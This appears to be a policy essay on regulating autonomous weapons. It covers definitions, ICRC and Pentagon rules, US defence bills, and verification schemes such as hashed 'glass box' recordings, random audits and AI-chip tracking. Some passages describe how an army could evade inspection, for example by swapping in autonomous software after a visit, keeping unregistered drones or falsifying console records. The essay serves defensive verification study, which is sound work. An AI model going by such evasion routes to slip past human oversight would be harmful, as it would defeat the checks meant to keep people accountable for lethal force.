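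The strict rule also depends heavily on its definition of an autonomous weapon. The bill *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) uses the common definition, a weapon that can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. Another Senate bill covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without such intervention, and the "or" makes this definition much wider. A drone that follows a truck its pilot marked and can engage it on its own would fall under the wider definition but not the common one. A drone that only draws a box around a truck and waits for orders might also fall under the wider definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap exposed by the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

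A requirement for human approval can also become a formality. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI could propose targets faster than people could authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who approves a target every few seconds formally decides on each one but has little time to judge it. To rule this out, a treaty would have to require that officers have enough time and information to judge, which is what many diplomats mean by meaningful human control. It would also have to explain how an outsider could check that they did.

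A programmer can cross this line just by deleting the approval step from a drone that already finds trucks. Sometimes changing a setting is enough. When Britain's rules in Afghanistan required a person to approve each target, engineers gave the Brimstone missile a second seeker that follows a laser spot. Aircrew could then choose in the cockpit whether to mark the target themselves or let the missile look for one.

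Whether the loitering drone may attack depends on how much the officer has to decide. The officer chose the road and the type of vehicle but never saw the truck. Under the strict rule, the drone must break off the attack when it loses the link, unless someone has already selected that truck. If choosing an area and a type of target is enough, the attack is legal, but then so are most autonomous weapons, because a person nearly always decides where to send them.

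### The Red Cross approach

In 2021 the ICRC proposed a treaty that would regulate autonomous weapons according to their risk, through two bans and a set of restrictions. The ICRC defines these weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" and accepts that some have lawful uses.

One ban covers unpredictable weapons, whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ICRC worries especially about systems that keep learning during use, because they could start to behave in ways nobody had tested. The other ban covers autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". For all other autonomous weapons, states would combine several limits:

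- The targets could be restricted to "objects that are military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.
- The weapon would operate only in a certain area, for a certain time, and at a certain scale.
- Forces would use it only in certain situations, for example where no civilians are present.
- People would have to supervise it and be able to step in or switch it off in time.

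Most automatic defences would meet these limits without a special exemption. A Phalanx shoots at missiles and aircraft close to its own ship, usually far from civilians, while sailors watch and can stop it. The Harpy could stay legal if its crew limited the search to a small area and a short time. South Korea has developed armed sentry guns for its border with the North. If such a gun could fire at intruders without a person's order, its automatic mode would be illegal. Forces might also have to redesign or give up some mines, because the ICRC thinks certain mines count as autonomous weapons.

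The ban on autonomous weapons that attack people is the clearest part of the proposal, but it is also hard for armies to accept. The ICRC gives an ethical reason for it, that sensors and software should not decide who lives or dies, and a practical one. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a camera can easily miss a raised hand or mistake a wounded man for one taking cover. But an army short of soldiers may see little sense in a weapon that can destroy an enemy truck but must ignore the squad that climbs out of it. The ban also doesn't protect everyone, because it depends on what the weapon is designed to detect, and a missile that recognises a tank still kills the crew inside.

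The ban on unpredictable weapons has the opposite problem. Few would object to it in principle, but "sufficiently" could mean almost anything. A strict reading of "explained" might rule out all image recognition based on machine learning, because nobody can fully inspect how a modern targeting model reaches an answer. Under a loose reading, a manufacturer could meet the standard with good test results.

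Many of these limits are only software settings, which an operator could easily change. The operator can widen the search area from two kilometres to 200 or extend the time from ten minutes to three hours. Keeping people off the target list is also a matter of programming. Developers often train object-recognition models on COCO, a collection of labelled images whose 80 categories include people, cars and trucks. A drone with such a model can already recognise people, and it ignores them because of a rule in its software.

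The loitering drone comes close to what the ICRC would allow, because the officer limited both the area and the type of target, though it could never lawfully pursue a truck's driver. But trucks are not military by nature, a civilian one might look much the same from above, and civilians may also use the road. Once the link fails, nobody can supervise the drone or call it off, so it would probably have to stop its attack unless the state adopted limits loose enough for a timer or map boundary to replace supervision. The case for allowing the attack would be much stronger if the crew had sent the drone after a radar in empty desert, with ten minutes to find it.

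### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive permits autonomous weapons, including ones that kill people, if their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government defended the term as flexible, because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and situations. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service. On Sayler's reading, nobody has to control the weapon by hand. A person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which "can then operate autonomously", so all the human judgment may come before launch.

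This flexibility lets the same policy cover a ship's gun that must react within seconds and a drone that has an hour to find a target, without a list of exemptions that would soon go out of date. But the department decides for itself what is appropriate, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

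The directive works mainly by having senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before troops use it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an "urgent military need".

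Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised guns and missiles that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. "Semi-autonomous" weapons are generally exempt too, because an operator has selected the "individual targets or specific target groups" they attack. The loitering drone may count as semi-autonomous if the officer has seen a convoy and sends the drone after it, since the convoy may be a specific target group. But if the officer only suspects that trucks use the road, the same drone is selecting its own targets, and the Pentagon should have reviewed it.

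After that review, the drone could still attack after losing its link. Under the directive, a weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask for further instructions. An attack on a truck on the marked road could meet this requirement if the time had not run out. The rules are stricter for semi-autonomous drones, which the 2012 version barred from choosing new targets after losing communications. So the Pentagon's policy could permit an attack that a strict human-decision rule would forbid, and that the ICRC's limits would probably forbid too.

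Congress has left the content of the policy to the Pentagon but has required it to report more on how the policy works. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 added yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires notice within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Congress separately if it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, so a temporary exception could last for years without much attention.

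The directive is also easier to change than a law. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days and to review it every year as AI improves. The order refers to AI systems that "respect the chain of command", but it doesn't set a minimum level of human judgment.

### The Senate framework and the 2027 defence bill

Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the yearly defence bill that would put much of the policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework based mainly on a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority accepted it into the draft. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", require designs that leave people with "ultimate human responsibility", and add what the directive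 lacks, a list of features that each system must have:

- operators can supervise it, step in and end its operation
- fail-safe mechanisms let people take manual control
- the people in charge receive enough data to monitor it
- it records the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- it operates in line with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The framework would also write the existing review process into law and set standards for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be valuable because a unit might otherwise never hear about failures that another unit has noticed in the same weapon. But the test office may struggle with the extra work, because the Pentagon's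 budget request for the year would cut its funding by two-thirds.

News coverage made the draft sound stricter than it is. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the central prohibition, which would bar AI from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". As long as "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, a commander could argue that the decision to launch involved enough human judgment. The committee was also not trying to stop autonomous weapons, since its text urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists a section that would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command.

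The required features might restrict the Pentagon more than the prohibition would. The loitering drone would meet them poorly after losing its link, because its crew could no longer supervise it or end the attack. The Pentagon might argue that a timer set before launch is a method of termination. The record of why the drone selected the truck would be destroyed along with the drone unless it had sent the data before the jamming began.

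The House draft was lighter. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for naming the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate draft set much more detailed minimum requirements but did not mention the directive's waivers, so it was unclear whether the Pentagon could still grant them. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let detailed rules expire after a year or two. Lawmakers would then have to revisit the rules before they went out of date, though a future Congress could let them lapse.

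The Senate never debated its own draft. On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). The House passed its version on 22 July. Negotiators combined that bill with the Senate committee's draft and released the result on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026).

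That bill runs to 4,110 pages, and public summaries don't show whether the Senate framework survived. The Senate committee's announcement doesn't describe the contents. The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, mentions autonomous systems only as a technology to accelerate, but this is weak evidence either way because a single page leaves out nearly everything. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. These sections cover how the military adopts autonomy and don't show whether the negotiators kept the list of safeguards, the ban on force without human judgment or the nuclear clause.

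The bill was also not yet law. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that, on the day the bill was released, the House and Senate seemed to have different plans for passing it. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded. Congress has passed a defence bill every year since 1961, so some version was likely to become law. The June framework is best treated as a proposal that both parties on one Senate committee supported, not as a limit on what the Pentagon may do.

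### No AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons

The most widely accepted rule, and the narrowest, is to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, and the wording appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. It is a political statement, without penalties or inspections, but it was the first time the two countries had made this commitment together.

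The rule would forbid a system that orders a nuclear attack on its own. It might not affect any existing weapon. The best-known possible exception is Perimeter, a Soviet system built to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Published accounts describe sensors that detect signs of nuclear explosions, a check for contact with the leadership, and a small crew in a bunker that makes the final decision. Russia could keep Perimeter under the rule if the crew still makes that decision, but not if software has replaced the crew.

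It is difficult to settle how much of the process counts as the decision. Before leaders order a launch, satellites and radars report an attack, computers analyse the signals, and officers present options. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that several American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI system that reported an attack with a high confidence rating could lead a president to launch within minutes, and a human would still have made the decision. The United States, Britain and France partly addressed this in 2022 by promising human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning, but leaves open how much of the analysis software may do.

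Congress took the same position in the defence act for 2025, which made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This policy guides the military but does not make a violation a crime. The Senate committee's framework would go further and categorically prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Under the committee's text, software could still recommend which cities or missile silos to strike.

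The word "detonation" matters because a rule about launching alone could leave a gap. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. If a person launched such a weapon and its software later chose whether and where to detonate it, a launch-only rule would not cover the software's choice.

This line would be harder for software to cross than the others, as long as a launch requires several people to check codes and turn keys, because someone would have to rebuild that process before a computer could order a launch. The growth of AI's influence on warnings and advice could be much harder to notice, with each update leaving officers a little less to check.

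Nuclear powers would give up little by accepting the rule, since none has said it wants to hand over the decision. The main argument against relying on the rule alone is that it doesn't cover conventional weapons. The rule would still allow the loitering drone to attack its truck, because the drone carries an ordinary explosive. Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces, as Ukraine's drones did in June 2025 when they hit Russian airbases that housed bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. A state that lost such bombers to an AI-guided attack might fear for the rest of its arsenal, even though AI had no part in any nuclear decision.

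In November 2026 the United States and China appeared to move beyond the nuclear commitment. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

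Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons. It might forbid the loitering drone's attack, or it might allow it if "involved" means only that an officer marked the road. Because there is no written text, neither government can hold the other to either reading. China's phrase is broad enough to apply to a chatbot. Both governments did put the Lima sentence in writing, though it is much narrower.

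## How could inspectors tell that a person chose the target?

If states agreed that a person must choose each target, they would need a way to verify that each party was keeping the agreement. Examining the weapon may not be enough, because the same drone can attack with either a person or software selecting the target, and the only difference may be a software setting.

Nuclear inspectors often had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, they could measure neutron emissions to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A drone gives off no similar signal to show whether a person chose its target.

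In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, points out that an army could pass an inspection and load software for autonomous attacks soon after the inspectors had left. He thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and gun mounts. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and he does not expect them to give these up soon. He therefore proposes checking attacks afterward, an idea he and Mark Gubrud, then a researcher at Princeton, first published in 2013.

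### Inspecting software and chips

An army is unlikely to show outsiders all of a drone's code, and much of it would be too complicated for them to judge. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes opening only the part that releases the weapon to inspectors. A short program called a checkpoint would control which instructions reach that part. It might accept target coordinates from an AI model but accept an order to fire only from a human operator's controls. Inspectors would read the checkpoint's code and assume that any part they had not seen could contain AI.

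Many existing weapons don't divide up so neatly, and Mittelsteadt expects that armies would have to introduce such designs gradually. A checkpoint on the drone also cannot show who is at the other end of the radio link. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that a computer elsewhere could send the order to fire, but they think the limit could still be useful because the weapon would have to stay in contact with that computer.

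Inspectors could also look for AI chips, which would probably reveal fewer secrets than reading code. But an ordinary processor may be able to run the AI on a small drone, so Mittelsteadt recommends looking for chips mainly as a first check.

Inspectors could check whether an army has changed a drone's software between visits by keeping a hash of the approved code and comparing it with a new hash on their next visit. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into a string of 64 letters and digits, and changing one word would produce a completely different string.

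However, armies update their software often, and every legitimate update changes the hash too. Inspectors would have to approve each new version, which would be slow and give them repeated access to the code.

Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that monitors the faint electromagnetic radiation from running electronics. If the pattern changed, inspectors would know that the software might have changed. A US-funded study used a similar method to detect malicious software and succeeded more than 99% of the time. But that study did not test whether a sensor could detect a change in who controls a weapon. Mittelsteadt also warns that worn circuits, power lines or radar jamming could alter the pattern.

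Harack and colleagues doubt that states would accept close inspection of their weapons, because an enemy could use almost any design detail to find ways to defeat them. They describe a possible workaround in which an army would load an approved AI model onto a weapon in a facility that both sides had checked, and the weapon would encrypt the model with its own key. Inspectors could later confirm that the model was unchanged, perhaps even from wreckage, without being able to read it. The researchers know of no hardware that can do this, and they guess that developing it would take several years, if it is possible at all.

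### How the glass-box scheme works

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) avoids most of these problems by not relying on inspection of the weapon's software. The treaty it proposes would require a person to select each target and order each attack, and the army would have to keep evidence that someone did. A treaty organisation, an international body set up to check compliance, could ask for that evidence later.

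The state would keep two recordings of each attack, one made at the operator's console and one on the weapon. A "glass box" would sit next to each recorder. Its hardware and software would be public, so that every party could check what it does. It would store only hashes and times, which the treaty organisation would collect soon after the attack. The state could not then change its recordings without being caught.

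Suppose an army uses a drone that fires a missile at a truck and then flies home:

1. Before the attack, the army registers the drone with the treaty organisation, whose inspectors check that the glass boxes work.
2. The operator and the responsible commander unlock the console with personal electronic keys. The operator watches the video, selects the truck and, at 14:03:41, orders the drone to fire.
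3. The console saves what the operator saw, the commands, the keys used, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The recording runs from just before the target was selected until shortly after the order to fire.
4. The glass box at the console computes a hash of this recording and adds the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the result a "use of force identifier".
5. The drone fires at 14:03:42. Its own glass box detects the launch, notes the time and stores a hash of the drone's data. The console sends its identifier to the drone, which stores that as well.
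6. The treaty organisation collects the hashes and times during a visit or through a secure connection.
7. Some months later, it asks for the recordings of this attack. It computes their hashes again, compares them with the ones it already holds, and watches the video.

If the army had edited the video in the meantime, the hashes would not match. If the drone had fired at 14:03:40, before the order, the times would be in the wrong sequence, though this test works only if the two clocks agree very closely. If the drone had been out of contact, it would not have received the identifier from the console.

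Governments might not trust each other's hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a solution from nuclear arms control, in which the parties use an American and a Russian function in parallel. The seal then holds as long as either one remains secure.

A hash can show that a recording has not changed since the glass box sealed it, but not that the recording was accurate or complete. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes similar records for civilian AI agents, lists incomplete recording and unclear human approval among the threats. An army that wanted to cheat would therefore try to get false or incomplete information recorded before the glass box computed the hash.

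### How many attacks would inspectors need to audit?

In a large war, the treaty organisation could not study every attack. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, suggests investigating suspicious attacks and possibly adding a quota of random audits.

The value of random audits depends on how often an army breaks the rule. If a share *f* of the recorded attacks are illegal, a randomly chosen attack is legal with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such attacks are all legal with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one illegal attack is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

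| Share of recorded attacks that are illegal | 100 audits | 300 audits | 1,000 audits | 3,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The total number of attacks barely affects these odds, as long as it is much larger than the number of audits. Three hundred audits are about as effective for a million attacks as for 10,000. But if 1% of a million attacks were illegal, the army would have carried out 10,000 illegal attacks. Random audits are good at exposing an army that regularly lets its drones choose targets, but they would probably miss a unit that did it only a few times.

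These figures also assume that auditors recognise every illegal attack in the sample. If they recognised only half, 300 audits would have about a 78% chance of detecting a 1% violation rate, instead of 95%.

The treaty organisation should choose the sample only after it has the hashes. Otherwise the army could prepare convincing recordings for the attacks it knew inspectors would examine. Inspectors can also improve their chances of catching cheating by examining the attacks where it is most likely. Altmann suggests auditing attacks in which drones reacted faster than a person could, or in which a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could have controlled.

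Governments cannot use a formula to decide how much risk of missing a violation to accept. According to War on the Rocks, when the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether a nuclear test ban needed seven inspections a year or three, both numbers were political judgments.

### Attacks that nobody records

A random sample of records can't include an attack that was never recorded. An army could keep a second fleet of unregistered drones, or remove the glass boxes from some registered ones and put them back before an inspection.

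For registered weapons, Gubrud and Altmann propose a reasonable way to detect an attack that the console didn't record. The glass box on the drone could have its own sensor to detect a missile launch or gunfire, so it would log the attack anyway. Inspectors would compare the drone's entries with the console's and check the boxes for tampering.

Hidden fleets are harder to deal with. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need a lot of development and testing, which would be difficult to hide. Their proposal relies on visits to factories and bases and on each country's intelligence services. Altmann adds that the treaty organisation could collect witness statements and search the internet, and a treaty could require soldiers and citizens to report violations.

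This is fairly convincing for a large swarm designed to attack warships or tanks. It is less convincing for small drones, which can run retrained public models, as some Ukrainian drones do. An army at war can also test new software in battle, where one more drone would hardly attract attention. Gubrud and Altmann claim only that their measures are enough for autonomous weapons aimed at people and at targets without strategic importance. They think weapons that threaten the strategic balance may need stronger checks.

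### Operators who approve without judging

Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult even to prove that a particular person gave the command. The electronic keys and the video of the operator's hands would help show this, but an officer could still approve whatever the software suggested without thinking about the target.

The proposal would set strict standards for the decision. The commander would need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". A commander without that information would have to hold fire. The operator would have to take one clear action to select the target, if there were several possible ones, and another to start the attack.

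With such a standard, auditors could check what was on the screen and how long the officer looked at it. The recordings would clearly show if an officer had approved 30 targets in five minutes.

But the same standard might forbid much of what armies now do with AI. Maven, for example, marks and ranks possible targets before an officer decides. Armies would probably insist on keeping this help, so auditors would have to decide how far an officer may rely on it. Two honest auditors could watch the same ten seconds of video and disagree about whether the officer had really decided.

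The recording would also begin too late to show how the target was found. In a case like the Minab school strike, it could show an officer ordering an attack on approved coordinates, but not that the coordinates came from an outdated database entry. To investigate that kind of mistake, the treaty organisation would need records of the whole targeting process, which states would guard even more closely.

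Gubrud and Altmann would exempt automatic defences such as the Phalanx if a person supervised them. They would also want each weapon to wait for a human decision for as long as it safely could. The glass boxes would record these weapons too, so inspectors could check whether an army was using the exemption for other purposes.

### Drones that destroy themselves

The scheme is easiest to apply to a large drone that returns to base. An FPV drone explodes when it hits its target and usually destroys any recorder on board.

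For self-destroying weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack. The station would then compute and store both hashes. This would preserve some evidence, but the drone's recording would no longer be an independent check on the recording of the operator. An army that had tampered with the control station could invent drone data to match a false recording of the operator. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these weapons still have to be worked out.

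The number of drones makes this problem bigger. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine had each built and fielded more than a million by March 2025. Inspectors could not visit that many, and most would be gone before anyone could collect their data. Inspecting the consoles would be more practical, since an operator can use the same console for many drones.

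Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons, because armies already routinely record their attacks. This is plausible for an expensive aircraft such as the Reaper. For a cheap FPV drone, a tamper-resistant recorder could add noticeably to the price, and a soldier who builds drones in a workshop near the front may have no recorder to install.

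Storage seems a smaller problem, at least for short flights. A minute of compressed video is roughly 40 megabytes, so two one-minute recordings for each of a million attacks would need about 80 terabytes, which a few large hard drives can hold. The hashes would fit on a phone. Harack and colleagues are more worried about weapons that operate for months and might have to store all their data on board. Moving the data to a military base would solve this, but would give outsiders more reason to doubt that it came from the weapon.

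Sending a million hashes separately would also reveal how many attacks an army was making and when. Harack and colleagues suggest sending them in daily or weekly batches. The army could combine all the hashes in a batch into a single code and later prove that a particular recording had been part of it. This would hide the number of attacks at first, but the army would have to disclose the full list before the audits began so that the treaty organisation could draw a fair random sample.

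### When jamming cuts the link

The identifier the drone receives from the console is the best evidence that the two were in contact. But terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut that contact.

Suppose a pilot selects a truck, the drone locks on, and jamming then cuts the connection. The console's recording is good evidence that a person selected the truck. But the drone may not receive the identifier, and it cannot send back its last few seconds of data. If its software switched to a bus 50 metres away, neither the recording nor the hashes would show the change.

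A treaty could treat every attack without a completed exchange as a violation. This rule would be easy to check, but it would ban terminal guidance whenever jamming worked, and it would let the enemy make legal attacks look illegal by jamming them. If the treaty instead accepted the pilot's recorded selection as enough, an army could claim that a pilot had chosen the target before the link failed, and inspectors would have no independent evidence of what the drone did next.

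Neither Altmann's article nor the 2013 paper says what should happen when jamming interrupts the exchange. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot block, so they could complete the exchange normally. For other drones, inspectors might have to rely on wreckage. The loitering drone that keeps searching a road after losing its link would be easier to judge, because no console would have a recording of anyone choosing the truck it hit.

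### Handing over the recordings

The army eventually has to show the treaty organisation its recordings, which could reveal where its operators work, how good its cameras are and what tactics it uses. Altmann would therefore delay this until the information no longer matters to the fighting, which he thinks could take months but probably not much longer than a year.

A one-year delay may be too short in a long war. If two armies are still fighting over the same ground with similar drones, a year-old recording could still help the enemy. A longer delay would protect more secrets, but Harack and colleagues warn that other states might then trust the system much less. They think checks made even years later could deter some violations.

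Ideally, a computer would check the recordings without showing them to anyone. Harack and colleagues consider this extremely difficult, because someone would have to turn legal standards into tests that a computer can apply. Until that is possible, human inspectors would inevitably learn some things unrelated to the treaty.

A state could also refuse to hand over a recording or say that it was lost in an explosion, which would sometimes be true. The treaty would need to limit how many recordings can be missing, because an army could otherwise claim to have lost the ones that show a violation.

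The scheme gives honest states a reason to take part. A state falsely accused of using autonomous weapons could produce a recording that it had sealed before the accusation, and the treaty organisation could confirm that nobody had altered it.

### Signs of autonomy seen from outside

Investigators can gather some evidence without help from the army they suspect. Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, proposes looking at how drones behave in battle and taking apart the ones that crash.

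If drones respond within a fraction of a second to something unexpected, a person probably did not direct the response. Large numbers also suggest that nobody is directing each drone, because people can hardly control hundreds of them individually. But large groups of drones can also fly along routes that someone programmed in advance, which few people want to ban. Kallenborn therefore thinks a stronger sign is that the whole group changes its behaviour when something unexpected happens.

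Wreckage can provide stronger evidence. If a drone had no way to receive commands, it probably operated on its own, but investigators would have to rule out a fibre-optic connection as well as a radio. Flight logs, images and software may also survive, as the object-recognition code did in the Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia.

Kallenborn thinks the absence of an AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone could not attack autonomously. Mittelsteadt's warning about ordinary processors suggests this is too confident, at least for small drones. Finding an AI chip proves little either way, as Kallenborn agrees, because the same chip can help a drone follow a target its pilot selected.

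Armies can make such investigations harder by encrypting their software or building drones that destroy their own electronics. The investigators may also belong to the other side in the war. In 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Turkey's top defence-industry official denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, though he said Turkish drones could carry such technology. A sealed recording from the operators' console might have helped settle the dispute.

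Outside evidence and glass boxes would therefore work better together. Wreckage can reveal an attack that an army never recorded, and the treaty organisation can use a suspiciously fast response to decide which recordings to request. Intercepted orders might also help, though intelligence services are often reluctant to share what they intercept.

### Checks by the buyer

Countries that import weapons could start checking them without waiting for a treaty. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises a proposal by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah for African governments. They cite a study that counted 167 drone systems with autonomous features that the African Union and 19 African countries acquired between 2000 and 2024. The buyers often had no independent way to check what the software did.

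Gor and Yeboah want contracts to require suppliers to declare all autonomous functions and provide test evidence. Experts from a shared regional body would examine the weapon on delivery and again after each software update. If the supplier's claims proved false, the buyer could suspend or end the contract.

A buyer can demand access that a rival state would never get, and repeated tests partly solve the problem of software changes. But these checks protect the buyer from its supplier and do little to reassure a neighbouring country, because the buyer could still change a setting after the tests or use the weapon in a forbidden way. They also don't cover countries that build their own drones, as Russia and Ukraine do.

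### What exists so far

The main parts of the glass-box scheme already exist. Hash functions are in everyday use, and armies routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. Harack and colleagues agree that the scheme needs some changes to how armies handle their data but no speculative technology.

Nobody had put these parts together and tested them by the time Altmann wrote in April 2024. He called on researchers to develop the glass boxes in simulations first and to study systematically how an army could cheat. Tests on real weapons would come later and need governments' cooperation.

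Harack and colleagues rate the possibility of verifying rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today, and as "limited" even after five years of serious effort. They are more optimistic about checking what happens in data centres. Their doubts about weapons are mainly political, because armies have a lot to lose by letting outsiders see how their weapons work.

Negotiators in Geneva have not yet agreed on even much simpler requirements. In March 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked them to restore the draft text's wording on traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a weapon came to attack its target. If an army does not have to keep the records needed for this, a treaty organisation would have little to inspect.

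States could try the scheme before agreeing on a treaty. Altmann suggests that they voluntarily give the hashes to a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a recording is authentic. Two rivals could begin with a few large drones that return to base, since both recordings usually survive. This would test the equipment and show how much each side was willing to reveal, but it would leave out the small one-way drones that are hardest to check.

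## Would watching chips and data centres reach military AI?

Finished weapons are hard to check, but inspectors could check the computers that developers use to build AI. A drone fits in a van, but training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips running for months. Harack and colleagues, who are sceptical about inspecting weapons, think checks on AI in data centres could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. A treaty against superintelligence would depend on such checks. Whether they could also limit AI in weapons depends largely on how much computing a weapon's software needs.

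### Why inspectors would count chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares AI chips with other things a developer needs. Algorithms and data take up so little space that a developer could easily hide them. Electricity is easy to measure, but nearly every business uses it. A large stock of AI chips is bulkier than data and has fewer ordinary uses than electricity.

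The chips also come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could in principle follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the others could be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

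*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may not need one large building. With distributed training, several sites can work on the same model and exchange updates over the internet. Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, chips might report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. The paper found that most of the methods it examined still needed years of research, but that physical access could often make up for missing technology.

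### Four claims to check

Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, organisations would declare their large stocks of AI chips and what they use them for. The scheme covers work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. Inspectors would check four claims:

- The declared work really took place as described.
- That work followed the rules, for example because the finished model passed a safety test.
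- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre, or many small ones that work together.

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever claim inspectors checked least well.

Inspectors could confirm that declared work took place by rerunning random pieces of it and comparing the results. They would need a computer that both sides trust, because the work could reveal valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and run the machines while the other side controls what information leaves the building.

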